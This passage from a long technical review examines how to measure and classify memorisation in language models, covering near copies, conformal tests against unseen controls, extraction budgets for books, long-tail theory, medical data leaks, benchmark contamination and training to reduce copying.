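The reference is also imperfect in two ways, which Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the code had also been in the earlier training data, which makes the reference look better at guessing than it is. The later stage may have improved the target's programming in general, so some of its extra successes may reflect skill rather than memorisation.

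### Removing one copy or all copies

Comparing models trained with and without a passage works well if the passage occurs once in the training data, but if it occurs many times, removing one copy leaves the others in place. A model trained on 299 web pages containing the lyrics of a popular song will reproduce them just as well as one trained on 300. The difference between the two models is close to zero, so the song counts as unmemorised even though both can recite it.

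Zhang and colleagues' data show that training on one copy of a text can improve a model's accuracy on another copy as much as on the first. A news story about archaeologists in Israel had a memorisation score of 0.378. Training on it also improved accuracy by exactly 0.378 on a second copy, which had a different web address and was not in the training data.

A few copies are enough to distort the score. Each model in that study was trained on a random quarter of the documents. If a document has one other copy, 75% of the models trained without the document were also trained without the copy. With five other copies, only 24% were trained without any of them, and with ten, only 6%. As expected, among the documents in the news collection that had near copies, those with more copies tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.39.

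*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) later showed that memorisation scores can fall while the risk of extraction rises. The researchers fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. Most of the answers were unique, but 100 appeared in five versions that differed by a token or two. They measured memorisation by the change in loss, and extraction by the BLEU score between the true answer and the model's.

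| Type of answer | Counterfactual memorisation | BLEU score of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near copies | 0.495 | 0.363 |

Answers with near copies scored about a third as high for memorisation as unique answers, yet the models reproduced them about five times more accurately. The scores were lower because a model that had not seen one version had a 15 in 16 chance of having seen at least one of the other four. The experiment was small and the near copies were artificial. Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at how much every training example contributes to a passage. The most influential example had about nine times the effect of the next for unique answers, but only 1.3 times for answers with near copies.

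Removing one copy shows whether a particular document made a difference, so it is still the right test for some purposes, such as deciding whether to let a developer use that document. But it doesn't show whether the model has stored the text. Someone whose telephone number appears in six forum posts gains little from learning that removing any one post would make no difference, because the model could still have learned the number from the others.

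To find out whether the model has stored a text, a developer would have to remove all the copies and near copies together and retrain. The song and the open-source licence would then score high, while the counting numbers would still score close to zero.

In their main experiment, Ghosh and colleagues removed every exact copy of a string but kept close variants. For a song, that would leave in every page with a misspelling or a different line break. Cooper and colleagues set a stricter condition, treating a sequence as absent from the training data only if the data contain nothing within a chosen distance of it.

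The result depends on the distance chosen. If it's too small, altered copies remain and the model can still learn the text from them, while too large a distance also removes the material from which a model could have learned the pattern. If every rising list of numbers counted as a near copy of the run from 7,301 to 7,350, for example, a model trained without those lists might be unable to count, and the run would wrongly appear to be memorised. The share-option notices are a harder case. A model trained without any notices from that template could not produce the wording, so the wording is stored text. But whether a single notice counts as memorised depends on whether one regards the others as copies of it or as examples of a pattern. For code, the distance would also have to account for similarity in meaning. The functions that OLMo-3-32B had reproduced in different words had an average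 of 83 counterparts with similar meaning in the later training data, compared with 14 for functions that it hadn't reproduced.

In copyright, the work is a natural unit to exclude. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a comparison with a model that never had access to certain protected works. The name comes from an engineering practice in which a team builds a compatible product from a description, without seeing the original. The definition depends on how likely a user of such a model would be to produce something substantially similar to one of the excluded works. Excluding whole works avoids the mistake of removing only one copy of a song, but a developer would still need to find the lyrics wherever other pages quote them.

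The table applies the measures to the four test strings, again assuming that the model completes each one exactly. Contextual and counterfactual memorisation have the same problem with copies, so they share columns.

| Test string | Counterfactual or contextual, one copy removed | Counterfactual or contextual, all copies and near copies removed | Prior-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers counting upwards | Near zero | Near zero, if other counting sequences remain | High ratio, so probably memorised |
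| Open-source licence | Near zero | High | High ratio, so probably memorised |
| Telephone number seen once | High | High | Memorised |
| Chorus of a popular song | Near zero | High | High ratio, so probably memorised |

If one copy of each passage is removed from the training data, only the telephone number counts as memorised. The test picks out the number because it is rare, not because it is harmful. It misses the song, and it would flag the soup recipe if the recipe were equally rare.

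Retraining the model without any copies of a text correctly shows whether the model had stored it, whatever the text is, but each text requires a new training run. This method also puts the licence and the song in the same category again. The prior-aware test doesn't separate them either. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that it could filter out generic boilerplate in copyright disputes, but they also report that some boilerplate, such as companies' terms and conditions, was among the high-scoring text.

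## Testing a memorisation claim against text the model never saw (2025–2026)

Retraining a model without a text is a sound test of memorisation only if the developer can find every copy of the text. Developers usually search for matching strings. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted passages found this way and retrained, but the new models still completed many of them.

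### Completing deleted passages

The researchers trained models with GPT-2's design, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

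They repeated this with four filters. The most lenient deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The others deleted any stretch of text that shared a shorter run of tokens (an n-gram) with one of the passages.

| Filter deletes text that shares | Training text deleted | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| all 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| any run of 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
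| any run of 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| any run of 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The other model sizes gave similar results. The paper also reports results for 50-token suffixes, but all four percentages match these to the hundredth of a point, which looks like a copying error. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the most lenient deletion on 1,000 passages that OLMo-2-1B had memorised, and the retrained model still completed 74.4% of them. One memorised passage was an advertisement for a genealogy site ("Find more Karri relatives"). Deleting exact copies of it would leave any pages that differ only in the surname.

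Liu and colleagues looked for the same explanation in their own data. The search was slow, so they ran it for only six of the passages that the new models still completed. All six had close variants in the training data. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages quoted with an ellipsis or different capitalisation. After the strictest filter, most of the surviving passages were patterns, such as the ten times table or the letters of the alphabet. One exception was a list of US presidents with their terms of office, which a model could know from documents that word it differently.

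A second experiment showed that a model can learn a text from data that contain no long passage from it. The researchers took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including a newspaper article and a company's blog post, and made 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions they replaced tokens at random, and in others they changed the case of letters. They fine-tuned existing models on the damaged versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the texts exactly after training on versions in which half the tokens were random. A search for matching strings would not have found that text in the fine-tuning data.

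### Were the passages really gone?

Cooper and colleagues replied in 2026 that such results do not make extraction unreliable as evidence of memorisation. They count near copies of a text as training data, so by their standard the Sixth Amendment remained in the data and a model that completes it has memorised it.

They are right about the Sixth Amendment, but their reply doesn't cover every case. Liu and colleagues' search allowed almost 20 edits in a 50-token passage, so some of the relatives it found are not copies in any ordinary sense. One deleted passage was a contents list that ran "Problem 1", "Problem 2" and so on, which the model could complete because it can count. One of its relatives was a list of numbered articles, which would not qualify as a copy under the five-token tolerance that Cooper and colleagues use elsewhere for near-verbatim copies.

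The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues found no passage that a model had produced without either a near copy or a recognisable pattern to draw on, and they criticised the practice of defining training data by n-grams. Their experiments show that a completed passage may be a stored near copy or a good guess, and that string matching can't reliably distinguish the two. Cooper and colleagues therefore measure how well the model does on comparable text that it can't have seen in any form, instead of searching for copies.

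### Setting a threshold with unseen text

Their method is a conformal test, a standard statistical technique that ranks a new case among known ones. It has four steps:

1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates, and a number N of matched controls. For an encyclopedia, the candidates could be articles from before the model's training cutoff (the date when its training data end) and the controls articles from after it, of the same length and format.
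2. Fix the model, the prompts and the decoding method, and use them to score every passage. The usual score is the probability that the model generates the suffix when given the prefix.
3. Calculate a conformal p-value for each candidate: p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
4. Count the candidate as memorised if its p-value is no higher than α, the acceptable false-positive rate, which the tester must choose before seeing any scores. The false-positive rate is the share of unseen passages that would wrongly count as memorised.

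The last two steps amount to setting a threshold. Let K be α × (N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score, and a candidate must score above it.

The last seven words of the bakery sentence had a probability of 0.044. Suppose a tester collects 19 delivery notices written after the model's training cutoff. The three highest-scoring have probabilities of 0.030, 0.009 and 0.002, and the other 16 are all below 0.001. The tester also has two other notices from the training data. All these scores are invented.

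| Candidate | Score | Controls at least as high | p-value | α = 10% (threshold 0.009) | α = 5% (threshold 0.030) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery notice | 0.044 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Memorised | Memorised |
| School notice | 0.012 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Memorised | No claim |
| Hotel notice | 0.0015 | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 | No claim | No claim |

If the bakery notice were one more unseen notice of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 20. With 19 controls, 5% is therefore the lowest false-positive rate the test can guarantee. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 controls.

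The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the true rate for a given set will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who runs 5,000 unseen passages at the target rate should expect about five false alarms.

The test also handles prompts that ask a model to repeat a given sentence, which had been a problem for definitions of extraction since 2020. Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 newer passages, which served as controls. It successfully repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the controls. Because it did as well on the controls, the results give no reason to count any passage as memorised, and the test needs no special rule against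 such prompts.

Exposure, the measure for planted secrets, is a special case of the same calculation. If the unplanted strings serve as controls, the planted secret's rank divided by the number of strings is its p-value, and exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that p-value. An exposure of 10 therefore corresponds to a p-value of about one in a thousand. The conformal test extends this comparison to ordinary prose, where nobody can list the alternatives.

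### How much of Wikipedia is memorised?

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data end. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The researchers began with the usual check, whether the model exactly completes a passage from its fifty-token prefix under greedy decoding.

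| Suffix length | Training passages completed | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee. It is slightly higher than the share of controls that the model completed, because the formula adds one to the count. For ten-token suffixes, dividing the floor by the apparent extraction rate of 7.54% gives a spurious share of about 24%. A researcher who tested only training data would have attributed the full 7.54% to memorisation, although the controls don't show which of the completed passages are spurious. Single-token suffixes are almost useless for this comparison, because the model got 65% of training passages right and 58% of the controls. The floor for fifty-token suffixes comes from one completed control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.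 The usual length of fifty tokens therefore works well, at least for encyclopedia prose.

Some published work still counts short matches. Cooper objects that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the study plaintiffs had asked about citing, counts matches far shorter than that norm and includes no controls. Its main measure accepts any matching run of five or more words. Some of its prompts may also have contained parts of the text the model was supposed to recall.

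Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a suffix exactly, so the researchers also scored each suffix by its probability when the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. They could then choose a threshold for each length that gave a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The threshold was 0.95 for ten-token suffixes, because the model could predict some unseen passages almost perfectly, and 0.0000089 for fifty-token suffixes, because unseen text almost never reaches even a tiny probability over that length. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they estimated that 1.06% of the training passages were memorised by the ten-token test and 2.64% by the fifty-token test. Longer suffixes therefore reveal more memorisation, even though they produce fewer exact copies.

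Larger models still memorised more when each had its own threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimates were 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 9.1% for the 13-billion model and 11.4% for the 32-billion model. Better guessing therefore does not fully explain the increase with size that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022, although the two larger models were level at the strictest false-positive rate tested.

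These estimates depend on the controls. If some controls contain old text, the threshold is too high. The researchers found 12 such passages among the 5,000, and removing them raised the estimate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. The threshold is too low if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, which may be the case here because articles about 2024 contain many names and events that were not in the model's training data. A model might predict part of a 2022 article because it was trained on news reports about the same events, even if it was not trained on the article itself. Newer articles do not control for that knowledge, so some of these predictions may be counted as memorisation.

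### Four books and their successors

A publisher or author usually wants to know how much of one book a model has memorised, not the average for a large collection. Cooper and colleagues therefore compared four books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They moved a window through each book, gave the model fifty tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce the next fifty.

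The threshold for each pair was the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten. A passage counts as memorised if it scores above this threshold, which means the model predicts it better than anything in the newer book. This is not a conformal test, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent draws from a population, and it does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

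| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | almost none |

The threshold of 10^−21 is so small because it applies to the product of fifty token probabilities. It corresponds to an average of 0.38 per token, or a perplexity of about 2.6. Apart from quotations, no fifty-token stretch of *The Secret of Secrets* was that predictable, but such stretches cover more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. The results don't depend much on the threshold. When the researchers made it 100,000 times higher, the share covered fell only to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code* and to 46.4%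 and 28.4% for the next two books.

*Killer Instinct* is a useful check on whether a book's age alone makes its prose more predictable. It came out in 2006, 19 years before its control, so if age were enough, the test should have flagged much of it, but it flagged only one window. However, a famous novel is also discussed in reviews, summaries and fan sites, which could help a model predict its names and plot. The comparison can't separate that help from memory of the book itself, although it's hard to see how reviews could explain long runs of ordinary narrative.

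### Stored, but out of reach

Memorised passages with probabilities this low would never appear in practice. If a model generates a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. For small p, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. The table gives some examples for a fifty-token suffix.

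| Probability of the suffix | Average probability per token | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.81 | about 100,000 |
| 10^−21 | 0.38 | about 3 × 10^21 |

At a thousand attempts a second, the last of these would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore took 100,000 attempts as an example of a realistic limit. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but within that limit a user could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ.

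They concluded that "extractable memorization" had been covering two different properties, and proposed a definition with two conditions. A passage is extractably memorised if

1. its score is above a threshold set by matched controls, and
2. a fixed procedure generates it within a stated number of queries, with at least a stated probability.

The first condition concerns what the model has stored, and the second concerns what a user could extract. The old test did not separate them. It used a single greedy decoding attempt, which could miss stored text or reproduce text that was only predictable. Under the two conditions, predictable text fails the first, however easily the model produces it, and a novel the model has stored only faintly meets the first but fails the second.

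The second condition depends on the method of generation as well as the number of attempts. Random sampling would need 67 attempts for a 95% chance of producing the end of the bakery sentence, but greedy decoding produces it in one. The definition therefore accepts any decoding method that uses a comparable amount of computation. In one experiment, the researchers used beam search, which follows many promising continuations at once. With about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, including some text that would not have appeared in 100,000 random attempts.

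All the figures for the book also assume that the user supplies the preceding fifty tokens word for word. A researcher who has the book can do this, but the figures overstate what an ordinary reader could get. Cooper and colleagues offer the budget of 100,000 only as an illustration, and a different budget would give a different answer for the same model.

### Choosing the controls

The test removes spurious cases only if the controls are predictable for the same reasons as the candidate. Suppose the Wikipedia experiment had included a fifty-token passage that counted upwards. The model would give it a probability close to 1, far above the threshold of 0.0000089, so the test would classify it as memorised. The false-positive rate of 0.1% is an average over all kinds of Wikipedia text, and for counting sequences alone the rate could be close to 100%. This hardly affects an estimate for Wikipedia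 as a whole, because the controls should contain about as many such sequences as the candidates, but it could make the result for a single passage wrong.

The remedy is to compare counting sequences with other counting sequences. Cooper and colleagues informally tried something similar with Llama 3.1 70B. The model readily continued a repeated "I love you", but it did the same with the repeated nonsense phrase "green pizza telescope", so its success with the first is not evidence of memorisation. But a tester has to recognise what makes a passage predictable before choosing controls for it. Controls can also be too similar to the passage being tested. New share-option notices based on an old template would contain the same wording the model had memorised, and so would hide the memorisation.

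Sometimes no good controls exist. Cooper and colleagues point out that there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other detective fiction or general English prose. They accept such comparisons if researchers describe the controls and limit their claims accordingly. A threshold based on general prose can show that a passage is more predictable than most writing, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation.

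A passage that fails the test may still be memorised. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data, and the model may have stored parts of it that a different prompt would elicit. A strict threshold, like the one in the ten-token Wikipedia test, can miss many stored passages because it counts only those the model is almost certain to produce. A developer therefore can't use a failed test to assure someone that a model has not kept their data.

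A short suffix can still be a good test if it is hard to guess. A seven-digit telephone number is only a few tokens long, but a model that has never seen it should give it a probability of about one in ten million. If the controls are other numbers in the same format, even a modest probability for the true one stands out. Ten tokens of Wikipedia make a poor test because they are often easy to guess.

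### Harmless text that passes

With suitable controls, the four test strings give the following results, again supposing that the model completes each of them exactly.

| Test string | Suitable controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers counting upwards | Other counting sequences that are not in the data | No claim, because the controls score as high |
| Open-source licence | New legal texts that don't reuse old wording | Extractably memorised |
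| Telephone number seen once | Other numbers in the same format | Extractably memorised |
| Chorus of a popular song | Choruses written after the training cutoff | Extractably memorised |

These results are the same as those from retraining without all copies and near copies, but they require only one model. This is the most practical of the proposed definitions for deciding whether a model stored a text, and unlike the comparison with GPT-2, it has a stated error rate.

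The test does not address whether reproducing the text hurts anyone, so it excludes spurious memorisation but still counts benign memorisation. The licence passes both conditions, as it should, because the model has stored it and will readily produce it.

The same thing happened when Cooper and colleagues prepared the control for *The Hunger Games*. *Sunrise on the Reaping* quotes earlier writing, and some of the quotations scored so high that the researchers had to remove them before setting the threshold. The removed quotations included lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", published in 1845, and from *The Hunger Games* itself. The model had evidently stored both, and the scores don't reflect the fact that anyone may reprint the poem while the novel is still in copyright.

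## Sorting memorised text by its consequences (2020–2026)

Even the best tests of storage put an open-source licence and the chorus of a popular song in the same class, because a model can store both. Separating them requires asking what storing each one leads to. A developer could avoid that question by building models that memorise nothing, but two mathematical results suggest that such models would be less accurate.

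### What a ban on memorisation would cost

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed an explanation for why accurate image classifiers fit nearly every label in their training data, including wrong labels and the labels of unusual examples. The explanation is based on the long tail, the many rare kinds of example that together make up much of a real dataset.

Suppose a program learns to name birds from 1,000 labelled photographs, 200 of which are each the only one of their kind in the collection, such as the only photograph of a particular species from below. A hundred of these kinds each make up one in a thousand of all bird photographs, and the other hundred each make up one in a million. If the program ignores all 200 photographs, it will have to guess on about 10% of future ones, nearly all of them from the first hundred kinds. Memorising the labels for those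 hundred would prevent nearly all of this guessing, but a single photograph does not show how common its kind is. The program therefore has to memorise all 200 labels, half of which it will almost never use.

Feldman calculated how much a program's error rate rises if it doesn't memorise rare examples, assuming a standard long-tailed distribution in which the nth most common kind is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Failing to fit one of these adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the program's expected error rate. If there are ten possible labels, a program that fits these examples no better than chance has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible program, whose error rate is about 15%. The extra errors fall mostly on rare kinds, so limits on memorisation can hurt small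 groups of people more than large ones.

A label such as "heron" reveals very little. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the argument to the whole content of an example. One of their tasks is a simplified version of language modelling. Each source has a hidden string of d random bits. A training example names the source and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. The program later sees another beginning from the same source and has to predict the next bit. It can't know in advance which bit it will need, so it has to keep them all. For a source seen once, a program whose error rate is within ε of the best possible must store at least

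(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Since (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the example, a program within one percentage point of the best must store about 86% of it.

In their other task, each category fixes some features of its members and leaves the rest random. From one example, a program can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to store the random ones too. Similarly, a language model that has seen only one invoice from a small firm can't tell which details recur on every invoice, as the payment terms may, and which change, as the customer's name may. Brown and colleagues concluded that in such settings an accurate model must memorise the peculiar details of examples from small groups, which are the data most likely to be sensitive. When they trained ordinary classifiers on artificial data of this kind, simple attacks recovered over 97%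 of the bits in examples that were the only ones from their category.

### How far the proofs apply to language models

Both arguments depend on examples that are the only one from their source. When Brown and colleagues drew as many examples as there were equally common sources, about 37% of the examples were of this kind. With twice as many examples the share would be about 14%, and it approaches zero as the data grows. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds memorisation necessary where a learner has just one relevant sample. Web text probably never reaches the point where every source has supplied more than one example, because people keep writing about new and obscure things.

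A more serious limitation is that the proofs treat sources as independent. In real text, a model can learn from other firms' invoices that customers' names change but payment terms don't. Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification for language, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. The nearest evidence from language is Ghosh and colleagues' finding that a model can't learn a language optimally without memorising part of some training strings.

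Large language models also can't memorise as much as the proofs require, because their capacity, as estimated by Morris and colleagues, is far too small to store every rare passage. The theorems show that this limit makes a model less accurate, but not that the model has memorised any particular text.

Failing to fit thousands of rare examples makes a model noticeably less accurate, but in Feldman's calculation failing to fit one adds about 0.001 percentage points to the error rate. A developer who deletes a page containing someone's telephone number therefore loses almost no accuracy. The proofs are an argument against preventing all memorisation, but not against removing text that somebody has identified as harmful.

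### Lists of wanted and unwanted memorisation

The criterion in *The Secret Sharer* is whether the memorised text is irrelevant to the model's task. This works for a program that completes sentences in email, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no clearly bounded set of tasks, so it is unclear what it can safely ignore. They also found it hard to define facts in a way that separates those a model should learn from those it shouldn't. For example, an emergency service's phone number looks just like a private person's, but a model should learn only the first.

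Hartmann and colleagues mention that exact recall is itself useful for book reviews and news reports about speeches, which benefit from accurate quotation. But it can hinder a model when a prompt departs from the memorised text, for example by giving a mathematical constant a new value.

Satvaty and colleagues made desirability one of three dimensions of memorisation, alongside how closely the output matches the training text and how easily someone can retrieve that text. The undesirable effects they list include breaches of privacy, security and copyright, as well as bias, inflated test scores and reliance on outdated information. The desirable effects include knowledge of facts, command of grammar, and traces that let outsiders check what a developer trained a model on. The lists classify effects rather than passages, and one passage can have several effects at once. Researchers can measure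 the other two dimensions by comparing strings and counting attempts, but desirability has no such measure. Satvaty and colleagues add that even useful memorisation "always carries an undesirable risk". This seems too strong, since a correct copy of the MIT licence poses no obvious risk.

For some texts, failing to reproduce the exact wording is more dangerous than reproducing it. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) gives the examples of scripture, standard contract clauses, and drug dosages and warnings. A religious community may want its sacred text rather than a paraphrase, a reworded clause may have a different legal effect, and a dosage with one wrong digit could injure a patient. Speakers of endangered languages may also want a model to retain rare words and forms that it might otherwise lose.

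### Three groups in medical models

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, studied models that developers had trained further on medical text. They tried to sort actual output by its impact, dividing what the models memorised into beneficial, uninformative and harmful.

| Group | How the researchers identified it | What they found |
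|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Reading 800 runs of 50 tokens that Meditron-7B had copied from its training data | 118 about drugs, 39 about patient care, 28 about biomedical concepts |
| Uninformative | The same reading | 192 stock disclaimers |
| Harmful: exam answers | Removing an answer option from exam questions used in training and asking the model to restore it | Med-Llama-3-8B restored about 15% on one exam and 18% on another |
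| Harmful: patient data | Running a detector on 10,000 outputs of a model trained on hospital records, then checking each item against the records | 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names, 79 locations |

The beneficial and uninformative groups both count as benign memorisation, since neither harms anyone. The study adds a distinction between useful and useless recall, and the two were about equally common in the 800 passages. The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show what share of all memorised text was harmful.

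Much of the clinical guideline text that models reproduced had been memorised. Meditron-7B copied 30-token runs in 10.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for Llama 2, the model it was built on. The exam results are less clear evidence of memorisation. Without the extra medical training, Llama 3 restored 6.5% of the missing options on the first exam and 14.2% on the second. An older model, LLaMA, restored 2.8% and 6.0%, although its published fine-tuning data contain neither exam. Some of the restored options must therefore be good guesses or come from earlier training.

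The patient data raise the same doubt, because a detail can match the record without the model having memorised it. When the researchers read 200 outputs themselves, they found 30 identifying details that the detector had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's gender, which is easy to guess. They also found 98 sensitive details, including substance abuse and family circumstances, that fall outside the standard definition of protected health information, so a detector built on that definition wouldn't look for them.

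The training that led to these leaks also improved the models. After fine-tuning on 10,000 hospital records, Llama 3's first diagnosis was correct in 54.8% of new cases, up from 48.6%. A second model, Med-Llama-3, was most accurate after seven passes over the records, when it copied 30-token runs in 7.5% of cases. By the tenth pass its accuracy had fallen and its copying had risen to 11.6%. Stopping after the seventh pass would therefore avoid the extra copying that brings no benefit, but the model already copies a good deal by then. One would expect this from Feldman's argument, although the experiment doesn't show that the copying caused the improvement.

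### Memorised test questions

Li and colleagues class the recall of exam answers as harmful, even though the answers contain no secrets, because they think reproducing content specific to one dataset makes a model generalise less well. Memorised answers can also distort benchmarks, the sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. If a model's training data included the questions, a problem known as contamination, its score partly reflects memory. This harms those who rely on the score, such as a hospital choosing between two models.

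Zhang and Emami produced contamination deliberately. They took 1,000 questions from each of five benchmarks, added 50 of them with their answers to the training data, and kept the other 950 out. They then trained several versions of each of six models, changing only how strongly the training rewarded confident predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss exaggerates differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens, so training strengthens predictions the model already favours. As α went from 0 to 1, accuracy on the planted questions rose for every model and benchmark, by an average of roughly 21 percentage points for the largest model. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed; for example, the smallest model's accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 43.6% to 43.1%.

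A tester who used only the planted questions would have seen a large improvement in models that had become no better at answering new ones. The effect on a benchmark's total score depends on how much of the benchmark has leaked. If 5% of the questions had leaked, as here, a 21-point gain on them would raise the total score by about one point.

Memorisation can also help to show that a model was trained on a benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues describe how the makers of BIG-bench, a large benchmark, included a random string in its files. If a model gives that string an abnormally high probability, its training data probably contained the benchmark. Memorising a random string is a clear case of what *The Secret Sharer* called unintended memorisation, but here it is useful to auditors.

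### Facts learned by rote

The consequences of memorising a text can also change after the model has stored it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a small model memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as who was whose mother, with a meaningless token in place of words like "mother". After 20 passes, the model answered ordinary questions about these facts correctly 36% of the time. They then trained it for one pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, phrased as a normal English question, and accuracy rose to 76%. The model could now answer differently worded questions about facts it had only learned by rote, and could do so in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

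More repetition led to better results. In a test on who wrote invented books, a model that had made three passes over the facts in the rote stage answered 35% of new questions correctly after the second stage, and one that had made 20 passes answered 98%. The evidence that rote learning helps with reasoning is weaker. On questions that required combining two facts, accuracy stayed at 14% with up to 15 rote passes and rose to 36% with 20. It was 95% when the prompt included both facts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help models deal with new combinations.

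The same flexibility means that harmless facts can be misused. Wu and colleagues took a model that had memorised 100 pairs of mothers and children and trained it on statements that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children. The model then generated the same accusation about the other 50, while still correctly naming each child's mother. Inspecting the 100 original facts would have revealed nothing wrong with them.

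### Training a model to stop copying

Anyone who wants to remove harmful memorisation must first identify the harmful passages. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared 17 ways of preventing or removing memorisation and found it difficult to tell desirable from undesirable cases in real text. They therefore planted altered sequences in the training data and counted only those as unwanted. In a small model trained on number sequences, their best method cut the share of planted sequences the model reproduced from 34.7% to 0.06%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Planting makes the experiment easier to control, but a developer working with real text would still have to decide what to remove.

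Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, instead trained models to copy less of everything. They prompted each model with the openings of a million web pages and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. Another model paraphrased each passage. They then trained the original model to prefer the paraphrase y to the memorised passage x, by minimising

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) − log(p_new(x) / p_old(x)) ] )

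Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities before and during this training, β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original. The procedure treats licences and private letters the same way.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B and includes, for comparison, an existing method for unlearning a chosen set of books. The first two rows and the quotation row show how often the output largely matched the original. In the quotation test, the model had to give the openings of named books and poems that are out of copyright.

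| Measure (%) | Original model | After unlearning books | After ParaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages copied | 33.4 | 28.3 | 21.6 |
| Book passages copied | 15.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Creative writing: 11-token runs also found in The Pile | 17.3 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| Famous texts quoted on request | 26.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| General knowledge | 64.0 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics | 58.0 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Reasoning | 63.3 | 62.3 | 59.8 |

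Unlearning reduced copying from the chosen books but had little effect on copying elsewhere. ParaPO reduced copying everywhere, but the model did somewhat worse on knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Quotation, the only kind of copying in the table that users had asked for, fell by 94%, while the copying of web passages fell by only 35%. With another model, Qwen2.5 7B, the losses were smaller and mathematics improved, but quotation still fell from 31.0% to 12.5%.

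Chen and colleagues then built a version in which the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model's operator writes, stated whether copying was allowed. In roughly half of the training pairs it was allowed, and the model learned to prefer the original. They applied this method to Tulu 3, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, and mixed in ordinary training examples to preserve its other abilities.

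| Version of Tulu 3 (%) | Web passages copied | Famous texts quoted | Instructions followed |
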